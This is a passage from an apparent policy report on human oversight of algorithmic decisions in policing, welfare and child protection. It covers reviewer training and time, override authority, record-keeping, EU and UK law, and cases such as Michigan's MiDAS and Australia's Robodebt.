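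Presenting probabilities as counts instead of percentages can also change verdicts. Ulrich Hoffrage and colleagues (2000) gave German law students and legal professionals two criminal cases with DNA evidence. When the statistics were given as percentages, 13% of the professionals correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA, compared with 68% when they were given as counts. With counts, the share of professionals who would have convicted fell from 45% to 32%, and the share of students from 55% to 33%. Interpreting a face match requires the same reasoning, so the result is relevant to police and judges.

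But changing the format is not enough without teaching. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved such problems when they saw percentages and 24% when they saw counts. The problems also included every figure needed to solve them, while an official often has to find the local base rate first.

Recognising a tool's mistakes is a different skill, and people seem to learn it better from experience than from a warning. Jennifer Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* by training 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Some trainees saw the software make wrong diagnoses during practice, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the errors went on to check more of the relevant readings before accepting a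 diagnosis.

That did not reliably stop them from accepting a wrong one. A person can open the right screen and still misread it, or look at it only to confirm the software's answer. The experiment had 24 participants, too few to measure rare mistakes well. It still supports including wrong outputs in practice cases, as long as the trainer then shows which record would have exposed each error. For a child welfare score, a practice case might be a file in which the software has counted another family's referrals.

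Studies of training people to use AI have had mixed results. In an experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022), people received a short tutorial before making decisions with a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about that specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task. It didn't help people who were poor at the task, probably because they could not tell when their own answer was better than the model's.

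General AI courses may help less. In the ChatGPT trial described earlier, flawed advice misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course. This shows that completing a course is poor evidence that someone will catch a mistake. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Daily use may undo some of the training. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who relied on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola recommends training that deals with how people make decisions rather than how to operate the software, and testing staff after repeated use. An agency that tests staff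 only on the last day of a course will miss any later decline.

### Selecting people as well as training them

Some people are much better than others at certain tasks, whatever their training. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a face-matching study led by David Dobolyi. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and the researchers compared their judgements of how alike faces looked with those of six commercial and open-source systems.

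People's ability varied widely, and those with the highest scores were much more likely to judge similarities between faces as the software did. Dobolyi concluded that the systems perform about as well as high-scoring people, and that an average reviewer may be no better than a given system. Agreement between people and software sometimes differed for Black and white faces, and the difference varied by system.

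An average reviewer may therefore add little to a good system. Choosing better reviewers should help, but if the best ones rate the similarity of faces much as the software does, they may also accept an innocent lookalike whom the software has wrongly matched.

Experience does not guarantee ability. David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on the candidate lists that face recognition software produces when passport officials look for identity fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points, but they may have been better at the task before their training.

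Short courses seem to do little to improve facial comparison. Alice Towler and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, found that courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed they had improved. They found limited evidence of improvement after a three-day course. Police departments that send officers on a half-day course may therefore increase their confidence without improving their accuracy.

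Dobolyi argues that organisations should measure how good a person is at the task, just as they would for an AI model. The test has to be long enough to distinguish skill from luck. Someone who guesses whether each of 20 pairs of photographs shows the same person will score 14 or more about 6% of the time. With 100 pairs, a guesser would score 70 or more less than once in 10,000 tests. The pairs should include lookalikes that the agency's own software has confused, since telling two very different faces apart is easy.

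Selecting people who forecast well is harder, because nobody knows in advance what a defendant will do. An agency can still test whether a person reads the file accurately and notices the relevant facts. It can also use the case logs described earlier to see whose overrides turn out well, and give those people the most difficult cases.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Article 26(2) covers high-risk systems, which include many tools used in policing, courts, benefits and emergency care. It requires organisations using these systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This list does not include time, but a reviewer with four seconds per case seems to lack the necessary support.

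Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs design. Developers must build a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and interrupt the system. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, nobody may act on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

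A second reviewer catches fewer mistakes than one might expect, because both reviewers are looking at the same resemblance. Suppose each wrongly confirms 40% of innocent lookalikes. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16%, but the real figure is probably much closer to 40%.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act also covers AI systems that are not high-risk. Since February 2025 it has required developers and users of AI to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy", given the staff's education and the people the system will affect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and on itself to encourage such measures. Negotiators then disputed the wording, so an agency should check the amended text before relying on the original requirement.

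The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26(2), which had been due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agency that buys a tool now will probably still be using it when they take effect, so it should write these requirements into the contract.

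In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must make sure that the people who operate such a system are trained and assessed so that they can interpret its output and manage the risks, and must repeat the training periodically. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although a senior official can grant a waiver.

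The memorandum does not cover state and local bodies, which make most American decisions on bail, child protection and arrest. It would therefore not have applied to the Reno police or the county child welfare agencies described earlier.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which also covers only the federal government, links training to the impact of the decision. At the lowest of four levels it requires none. At the second, staff must have documentation on how the system works. At the third, they must also complete training courses, and at the fourth the courses must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff have taken them. These requirements are easier to audit than a general duty of literacy, but they verify only that staff took a course, and the face-matching research suggests that taking a course is a weak guide to what people can do.

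### How much time a review takes

If one reviewer receives 120 alerts in each eight-hour shift, they have four minutes for each, assuming no breaks or other work. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the file, compare the inputs with the records and phone someone, the 120 alerts need 30 hours of work, or nearly four reviewers. One person can finish 32 per shift. The other 88 join a queue, which grows to 440 by the end of a five-day week.

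Override rules can make the problem worse. Suppose accepting an alert takes one minute, but rejecting it takes 15 because the reviewer must write down reasons and get a supervisor's approval. In eight hours, the reviewer can reject at most 25 of the 120 alerts and must accept the other 95. If 14% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier fraud example, about 103 are wrong, so the reviewer will accept at least 78 wrong alerts, however well trained they are. A manager might wrongly attribute the 79% acceptance rate to automation bias and order more training.

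Requiring reasons is still a good idea, but when the consequences are severe, the agency should make accepting an alert take as much work as rejecting it. More time can also improve people's judgement. In an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022), people who had longer to decide were more likely to disagree with an AI's prediction when it was wrong.

An agency that can't hire three more reviewers could have its staff look at all 120 alerts for one minute each, which takes two hours and leaves time for 24 full reviews. A minute may be enough to see whether someone in a camera image is holding a gun, but it is unlikely to be enough to check a fraud flag based on two years of payments. The agency could also raise the threshold until the tool sends only 32 alerts a day. That will miss more real cases, but an agency that keeps the lower threshold will miss some of them too, because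 its staff cannot read the files properly.

The organization must also decide what happens to alerts that nobody has reviewed. An unreviewed sepsis alert should go to another nurse. An unreviewed fraud flag should wait or expire, because stopping the payment automatically would penalize the claimant for the agency's backlog.

The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of review with almost no time spent on each case. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the company's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 5,000 hours if they had spent one minute on each claim.

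Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it, rather than making predictions. Doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment and does not deny anyone treatment, because it applies to claims for care that patients have already received. Patients can still be left with a bill. The doctors were qualified to judge whether a test was necessary, but they could not do so in 1.2 seconds.

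### The power to refuse an output

A reviewer may have the skill and time to assess an algorithm's output but still be unable to reject it. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth whose algorithm predicts how long older patients will need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation. STAT found that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length (less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days), and that staff who departed from it risked discipline or dismissal.

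No forecast of an individual's recovery is that precise. A case manager who saw that a patient could not yet climb the stairs at home had good reason to override the prediction, but the target gave them a strong incentive to follow it. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. That may be true of the software, but staff held to such a target could not safely treat it as a guide.

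Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and managers' approval can make it rational for staff to go along with a system. On this view, people who accept wrong outputs may do so because they see that their employer rewards agreement, not because they are biased or careless. Spatola also argues that a right to override the system must be usable in practice.

The person with authority over a decision may also lack the training to make it. In Reno, Jager asked for advice when the licence and the match conflicted, as a new officer should, but his sergeant, DeSantis, told him to make the arrest. Training Jager alone might have changed nothing that night unless he could also have refused, or DeSantis had taken the same course. Supervisors who approve decisions therefore need at least as much training as the staff who bring cases to them.

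On 20 October 2025, software that scans camera footage for guns sent a false alert about a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been holding an empty crisp packet. A correct review of the alert did not stop the police response. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, and handcuffed and searched him.

In a letter to families, the principal said that the school district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, who did not realise this, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Armed officers confronted the student even though the human check had caught the software's mistake.

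The reviewers had read the image correctly, so more training in reading images would not have helped. They needed a way to call off the response. A cancellation should go at once to everyone who received the alert, and the person who calls the police should first have to confirm that the alert is still active. The caller should also pass on the image and say whether anyone has checked it, so the officers know they are responding to a software prediction and not to a report from a witness who saw a gun.

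If the gun is real, people could die while the school waits for a review, so it may reasonably alert the police and its reviewers at the same time. In that case the reviewers need a direct line to the police dispatcher. They also need to know that nobody will punish them for an honest mistake, since a reviewer who fears being blamed for a shooting will not cancel doubtful alerts.

An agency can stage a drill to check whether its staff have this authority in practice. It sends a false alert through the system, asks a junior reviewer to cancel it, and measures how long the cancellation takes to reach the last person who could act on the alert. If a supervisor overrules the reviewer or the message never arrives, the agency has found the problem before it affects an innocent person.

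## Recording the decision and allowing a challenge

A reviewer with enough skill, time and authority can still wrongly accept or reject the tool's output. A supervisor, a judge or the person affected can find the mistake only if the reviewer wrote down what the screen showed and why they made the decision.

### What the record should contain

The record should start with the output exactly as it appeared on screen, because a number and a "high-risk" notice may lead people to different decisions. It should also include the model's version, since an update can change the same family's score. The official should then add the probability they inferred, the checks they made and any evidence that did not come from the model or its inputs. Finally, they should record the response they chose, the alternatives they rejected and their reason for following or overriding the prediction.

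The official should write all this down before anyone knows the outcome. If a child is later hurt, the warning signs will look more obvious than they did on the day, and the official may misremember how much weight they gave those signs.

In the invented case below, a teacher reports that a seven-year-old, Leo, has been alone at night. The county's tool uses only past records, not the current report, to predict court-ordered removal within two years. It recommends an investigation at a score of 18 or more.

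| Item | Adequate record | Inadequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Output as displayed | "19 of 20. Investigate", at 10:42 on 3 March | High risk (19) |
| Model version | 4.1, in use since January | (blank) |
| Probability inferred | With the corrected score of 18, about 38 in 100 local families had a child removed within two years. That is not the chance that Leo was alone this week, which I put above 50%. | High |
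| Checks made | The tool had counted one incident last May as two referrals. After a correction, the score fell from 19 to 18. | Score reviewed |
| Independent evidence | Leo told his teacher on Monday and Tuesday that he had slept alone in the flat. His after-school club says his mother has started working nights. Against: the school nurse saw no injuries, and an aunt lives nearby. | Several earlier referrals |
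| Response | Home visit today by one caseworker | Investigate |
| Alternatives rejected | Closing the referral, because he may be alone tonight. Emergency removal, because the aunt may be able to stay with him. | None |
| Reason for following or overriding | Following. I would visit even at a score of 5, because of what Leo and the club said. | Tool recommends investigation |

Both screeners decide to investigate, and both decisions may be right. But the inadequate record would be worded the same even if the software had used another family's history. The only evidence that record cites is the earlier referrals, which the score already includes.

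A full record might take ten minutes, though the software can fill in the output and version. Ten minutes is reasonable before a home visit or an arrest, but one line is enough for a reminder call about a court date.

### Why following a prediction needs reasons too

Agencies often require more from staff who depart from a tool than from staff who follow it, as Allegheny County does with its high-risk notice. This makes some sense because an override sets one person's judgement against a tested model. But following the tool also has consequences for the family, and the official may have no better reason for following it than for overriding it.

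Suppose a screener has 20 doubtful cases in a month and thinks the facts support following the tool in ten and overriding it in the other ten. Following the tool takes one click, but overriding it requires a form and a conversation with a supervisor. If she overrides it only in the four cases where she is most confident, six families face an investigation she thought unnecessary. The agency's log then shows 80% agreement instead of 50%, which a manager could mistake for evidence that the tool is usually right.

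No published trial seems to have measured the size of this effect. Allegheny's screeners followed many of the mistaken high-risk notices, but the extra approval may not be why.

The simplest remedy is to use the same form for both choices. Staff may then fill it with stock phrases such as "agree, based on all the circumstances", so the form should ask for one fact that the model did not use and one that points the other way. A supervisor can read a random sample each month and return any reason that would fit every family. An official who has found nothing beyond the score should say so, so that the supervisor knows the decision rests on the model alone. A score alone may justify a phone call, but it does not justify removing a child.

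### What the affected person needs

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) points out that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, and pays less attention to whether the person affected by the decision can understand and question it.

To contest a decision, that person needs to know that the agency used a model, what data about them it used, and what part it played. They also need a reviewer who can change the result. A benefits agency could cover all of this in a short letter:

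"A computer program compared your claim with employers' records and flagged it. The records show wages from Hill Bakery in March, when you were claiming. An officer checked the flag and believes you owe $600. You have until 1 June to tell us if the wages are not yours. We will not take any money until a different officer has decided."

A claimant who has never worked at Hill Bakery will know what to dispute if a letter names the bakery, but would have to guess if it mentioned only "irregularities".

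The reviewer should see the original records as well as the score, and should not be the person who made the first decision. If an input turns out to be wrong, someone must correct it in the source database, or the error will affect the next score.

An agency sometimes has to delay notice, because warning parents before a home visit could put a child at risk. It may also need to conceal who made the report, but it can still tell the parents about the model afterwards. Judges also need to know when a model was used. In the Kentucky face recognition case, the detective allegedly did not fully explain to the judge how he had identified the suspect.

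### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency gave many claimants almost none of this. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claims with other records and could issue a fraud finding without human involvement.

In a later lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants said one of the system's errors was to spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and then lost their job would appear to have earned about $460 every week until the end of March. If they truthfully reported no wages in February, they would appear to have lied.

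Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found a 93% error rate. That rate applied to findings no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that a fuller review had found error rates of 85% for purely automated findings and 44% for those with some human involvement. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, but nearly half of those findings were still wrong. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

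Many of the people accused of fraud had no real chance to object. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices in 2014 inadequate, so people could not appeal in time. The claimants in *Cahoo* alleged that the agency sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. Among people who did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system is accurate, because few people may have known they could appeal.

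The agency added heavy penalties automatically. The State of Michigan (2022) describes how people lost pay, tax refunds and other assets without due process. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, and Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that a judge gave final approval 15 months later. Some victims got nothing from the settlement because, as Michigan Public (2022) reports, only people whose money the state first took after a certain date were eligible.

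### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law gives people more protection against such decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give one's view and to contest the decision. The GDPR's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern a child. A separate directive has similar rules for police and criminal courts.

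The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation could get a person to approve every output without reading it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). In that case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

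The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank usually could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

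The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it is less clear how it applies when a single agency both calculates the score and acts on it. Still, if a welfare office's staff follow a vendor's fraud score in 98% of cases, the office would have trouble arguing that they make the decisions. Its case log would be evidence against that claim unless it recorded independent reasons for the decisions.

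In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 that would make the contract exception easier to use. The changes would affect lenders more than public agencies, which usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

### What counts as an explanation

A second CJEU case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she could not tell from the score alone what had gone wrong.

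The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sets out what Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to a woman whose credit it had assessed. A company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It may help to say how different data would have changed the result, as in "With two years at your current address instead of four months, you would have passed."

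Officials could explain risk scores to families or defendants in the same way. The explanation describes how the model works, and recipients should not read it as advice. For example, staying longer at one address might raise a person's credit score without making them better at paying bills.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 still does little for someone whose caseworker really did weigh a score along with other evidence. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems, even when the decision is not fully automated (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the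 decision.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An agency could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to uses listed in an annex that lawmakers did not postpone. The claimant's reading seems closer to the text, but a court may have to decide.

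The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc argues that it may add little to the GDPR. It probably adds more for the decisions discussed here, because most of them involve a human. An explanation can also be a first step towards compensation. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry points out that people often need one before they can make a claim or go to court.

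### The change in British law

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which child protection and benefits files often contain.

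The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and a reviewer who approves outputs unread should not count as such involvement. But the new rules put more of the burden on the affected person, who often has to challenge a decision after it has taken effect. The rules work only if people read the notice and can wait for a review without being harmed by the delay.

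### Trade secrets, gaming and cost

Vendors object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU ruled that a company must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that always deny access to trade secrets. American courts have been more accommodating to vendors, as in *Loomis*. A public agency can avoid most of the problem by requiring disclosure when it buys the tool. Allegheny County's developers have published their model's variables, and the county still uses it.

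Another objection is that people will game a model once they know how it works. If a fraud model flags anyone with more than three addresses, a careful fraudster will register only one. This is a real drawback, but an agency can tell claimants which of their own records counted against them without publishing every rule and threshold. It can also show an easily exploited input to the reviewer but not to the claimant. Many inputs to risk scores, such as past arrests, are impossible to change. Some changes are welcome, as when a defendant learns that missed hearings raise the score and attends the next one.

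Records and reviews also take staff time. If Michigan's agency had spent half an hour on each of 50,000 cases, the work would have taken 25,000 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $1.25 million, about a sixteenth of the later $20 million settlement. The fuller figures suggest that such quick reviews would have missed many errors, but even three hours per case would have cost $7.5 million, well below both the settlement and the $47 million that the state spent on the system.

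## Assigning responsibility for a wrong decision

With a good record, a court or an inspector can reconstruct how an official came to arrest the wrong man or stop an honest claimant's benefit. They still have to decide whether responsibility lies with the official, the supervisor who approved the decision, the agency that adopted the model, the company that built it, or several of them.

Sometimes nobody is at fault, because a sound decision can end badly. Suppose a screener closes 100 referrals, each with a 2% risk of serious harm to the child, because investigators have more urgent cases. On average, two of those children will be seriously harmed, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will be. An inquiry into such a case should ask whether closing the referral was reasonable given the facts the screener had, or could have found, that day.

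### Who controls what

People should answer for a failure if they could have prevented it and knew, or should have known, enough to do so.

| | What they control | What they should know | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | The checks on this case, the response and the record | What the model predicts, how often its alerts are correct, and what the file contains | Skipping a check they had time to make, choosing too severe a response, hiding contrary evidence |
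| Supervisor | Approvals, workloads and how the team treats disagreement | Whether staff have the training and time to review outputs | Approving decisions unread, punishing justified overrides, ignoring warnings |
| Agency leaders | Whether to adopt the model, its threshold, staffing, appeals and withdrawal | Local error rates, the legal basis, and what complaints and appeals have found | Using an untested or unlawful tool, or keeping it after evidence of harm |
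| Developer | Design, training data, documentation and updates | Where the model fails and how customers are likely to misuse it | Careless defects, exaggerated claims, missing warnings |

In a hypothetical case, a city buys a model that compares housing benefit claims with payroll records and estimates the chance that a claimant is hiding wages. The developer designed it to match people by tax number and warns in the manual that matching by name produces many false alerts. The city's files often lack tax numbers, so its managers switch to names without testing the result. They also allow staff four minutes per alert.

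Suppose a system matches a benefits claimant, Ana Silva, to the payroll record of a warehouse worker with the same name and gives a 91% probability of fraud. Ben, a benefits officer, suspends her payments without opening the record, which is one click away and shows a date of birth that isn't hers. His supervisor approves the suspension in a batch of 40. Ana loses her flat before anyone hears her appeal.

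The city's leaders are the most responsible because they ignored the manual, ran no test and let staff stop payments before a hearing. Ben is responsible for skipping a check that would have taken seconds, and the supervisor for approving 40 suspensions without reading them. The developer put a warning in the manual but could also have shown it on Ben's screen.

Small changes to the facts would change this result. If Ben could not have seen the payroll record, he would have had no practical way to spot the error, and the city would be responsible for that too. If the developer had known that the model also confused people with different tax numbers but said nothing, it would bear much more of the blame.

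The supervisor's failure does not reduce Ben's blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between them. Compensation, however, is limited, since Ana should recover her losses only once. The city is the obvious body to pay her, and it can then try to recover some of the money from the developer.

### When nobody answers

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible, but Matthias concluded that this is unfair if the machine learns for itself, because neither of them can predict its behaviour. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

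The argument is weak for most of the tools that courts and welfare agencies use, which are fixed formulas that change only when someone installs a new version. Even with a learning model, an agency can know the error rate without knowing which predictions will be wrong. Allegheny County cannot tell which families will receive a mistaken high-risk notice, but it knows from test data that about half of these notices are not followed by a removal. Its leaders can decide whether that is acceptable and answer for the decision. The law often assigns responsibility this way already. An employer usually has to pay for an accident that a delivery driver causes at work, even though nobody at head office could have predicted it.

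More often, the gap arises because many people each contribute a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems grow more complex. In Ana's case, Ben could say he trusted the screen, and his supervisor could say Ben had checked. The city could say it bought a reputable product, and the developer could say its customers make the decisions, as SCHUFA argued about its credit scores. Before switching the model on, an agency can prevent some of this by naming one senior person who will answer for it.

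### When the last person takes the blame

The opposite failure is to blame whoever was closest to the harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people may blame a human who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

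John Naughton's newspaper column *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was clearly at fault for looking away, but had no say in Uber's decision to disable the emergency braking.

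Green gives the example of Robert Williams, an innocent Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system all blamed the way police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said the department had disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

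Green concludes that only a ban on police face recognition would remedy such harms. The error rate alone doesn't establish this, because a lead with a 4% chance of being right can still help a detective who checks it against other evidence. But police leaders who give detectives such leads need to set strict rules on what other evidence an arrest requires. Detroit agreed to such rules in 2024, when it settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000.

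### Whether the individual should be liable

The main argument for personal liability is that officials who could lose money or their jobs have a reason to read the case file. Some failures are also theirs alone. Better software would not stop a detective from leaving an alibi out of a warrant application, for example. When only the agency pays, taxpayers bear the cost, and the people who made the mistake may carry on as before.

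Liability can make officials defensive. Needless detentions rarely come to light, so officials held responsible only for visible mistakes would detain more defendants and remove more children from their families. If they were held responsible only for departing from a model's prediction, they would follow it even when the evidence in the case file contradicted it.

Personal liability is also a poor way to compensate victims, since few caseworkers could pay for a wrongful removal, and in practice they seldom have to. In *Police Indemnification*, Joanna Schwartz (2014) found that governments paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs received in civil rights claims against American police.

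These arguments support different consequences for different failures. The agency should compensate the victim whoever was at fault. Staff should face discipline for failures within their control, such as skipping a check they had time to make, and personal liability or prosecution if they hid or invented evidence. They should face none of these penalties for missing an error when they had only four seconds to review each case.

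### Green's case for institutional oversight

Most laws on human oversight put the duty on the person using the tool. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green finds problems with all three approaches. A token reviewer is enough to get round a ban on solely automated decisions, such as the GDPR's. Letting staff override the model helps only if they override the right outputs, and many do not. None of the seven policies that call for meaningful human input defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the model, understand how it works and weigh other evidence, but Green argues that these conditions either do little to improve decisions or are very hard to meet.

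Agencies often adopt a model because it predicts better than their staff, then contradict that reasoning by asking the same staff to find its mistakes. Leaders can also blame the reviewer for bad outcomes while crediting the model for good ones. Austria's employment service, for example, promoted its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

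Green would require an agency to justify a model in two stages before using it. In the first, the agency would write a report explaining why the model is suitable. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the model was. For other uses, the model's suitability would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the developers have tested the model for decisions with similar stakes.

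| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Model is not trustworthy | Humans decide, unless research shows that the model helps them | Humans decide alone |
| Model is trustworthy | The model mostly or entirely decides | Humans decide, unless research shows that the model helps them |

If people are to work with the model, the agency must also test them together. Researchers would first watch members of the public use the model on practice cases, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the test with the agency's own staff. The report would include a plan for monitoring staff after the launch, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

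In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the model. Green's example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

The main objection to Green's pessimism about human review is field evidence. Colorado's child protection teams made better use of a score than a fixed cutoff probably would have, and Allegheny's screeners caught many scores that were too low. This evidence counts against the general claim that people cannot oversee a model. It also supports Green's demand for evidence, because without trials nobody would know that a score helped in Colorado but made no detectable difference to a judge in Wisconsin.

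The best evidence comes from live cases, but Green would not allow live use until earlier tests had succeeded. Staff may behave differently with practice files, where a mistake harms nobody. A council could address this by approving a small randomised pilot with a fixed end date. The report should also compare the model with the agency's current process, which may never have passed any test.

### Robodebt

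Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of an automated government system. It used a calculation rather than a model that had learned from past cases which people were likely to owe money. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, a royal commission described it as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions.

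The scheme looked for people who had under-reported their wages while on benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would average A$500 a fortnight and appear to have failed to report that much in every fortnight on benefits. Claimants in Michigan alleged the same kind of error.

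The government then asked the person to disprove the inference, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains. If they could not, it demanded the money. Some of the supposed debts dated back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

In 2014 the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. Officials paused the scheme in January 2017 after public criticism, but it resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, found that it complied with the law. It ended in November 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

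The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reports that the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. People told the court about hardship, shame and suicidal thoughts, and one mother said that her son had killed himself after a demand for money he did not owe.

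The government promised to refund the money and paid a further A$112 million to settle the case. The judge thought the claims for unjust enrichment (keeping money without a legal right to it) were good but the negligence claims were weak, because the government probably owed the claimants no duty of care. A court could therefore order a refund more easily than compensation for distress.

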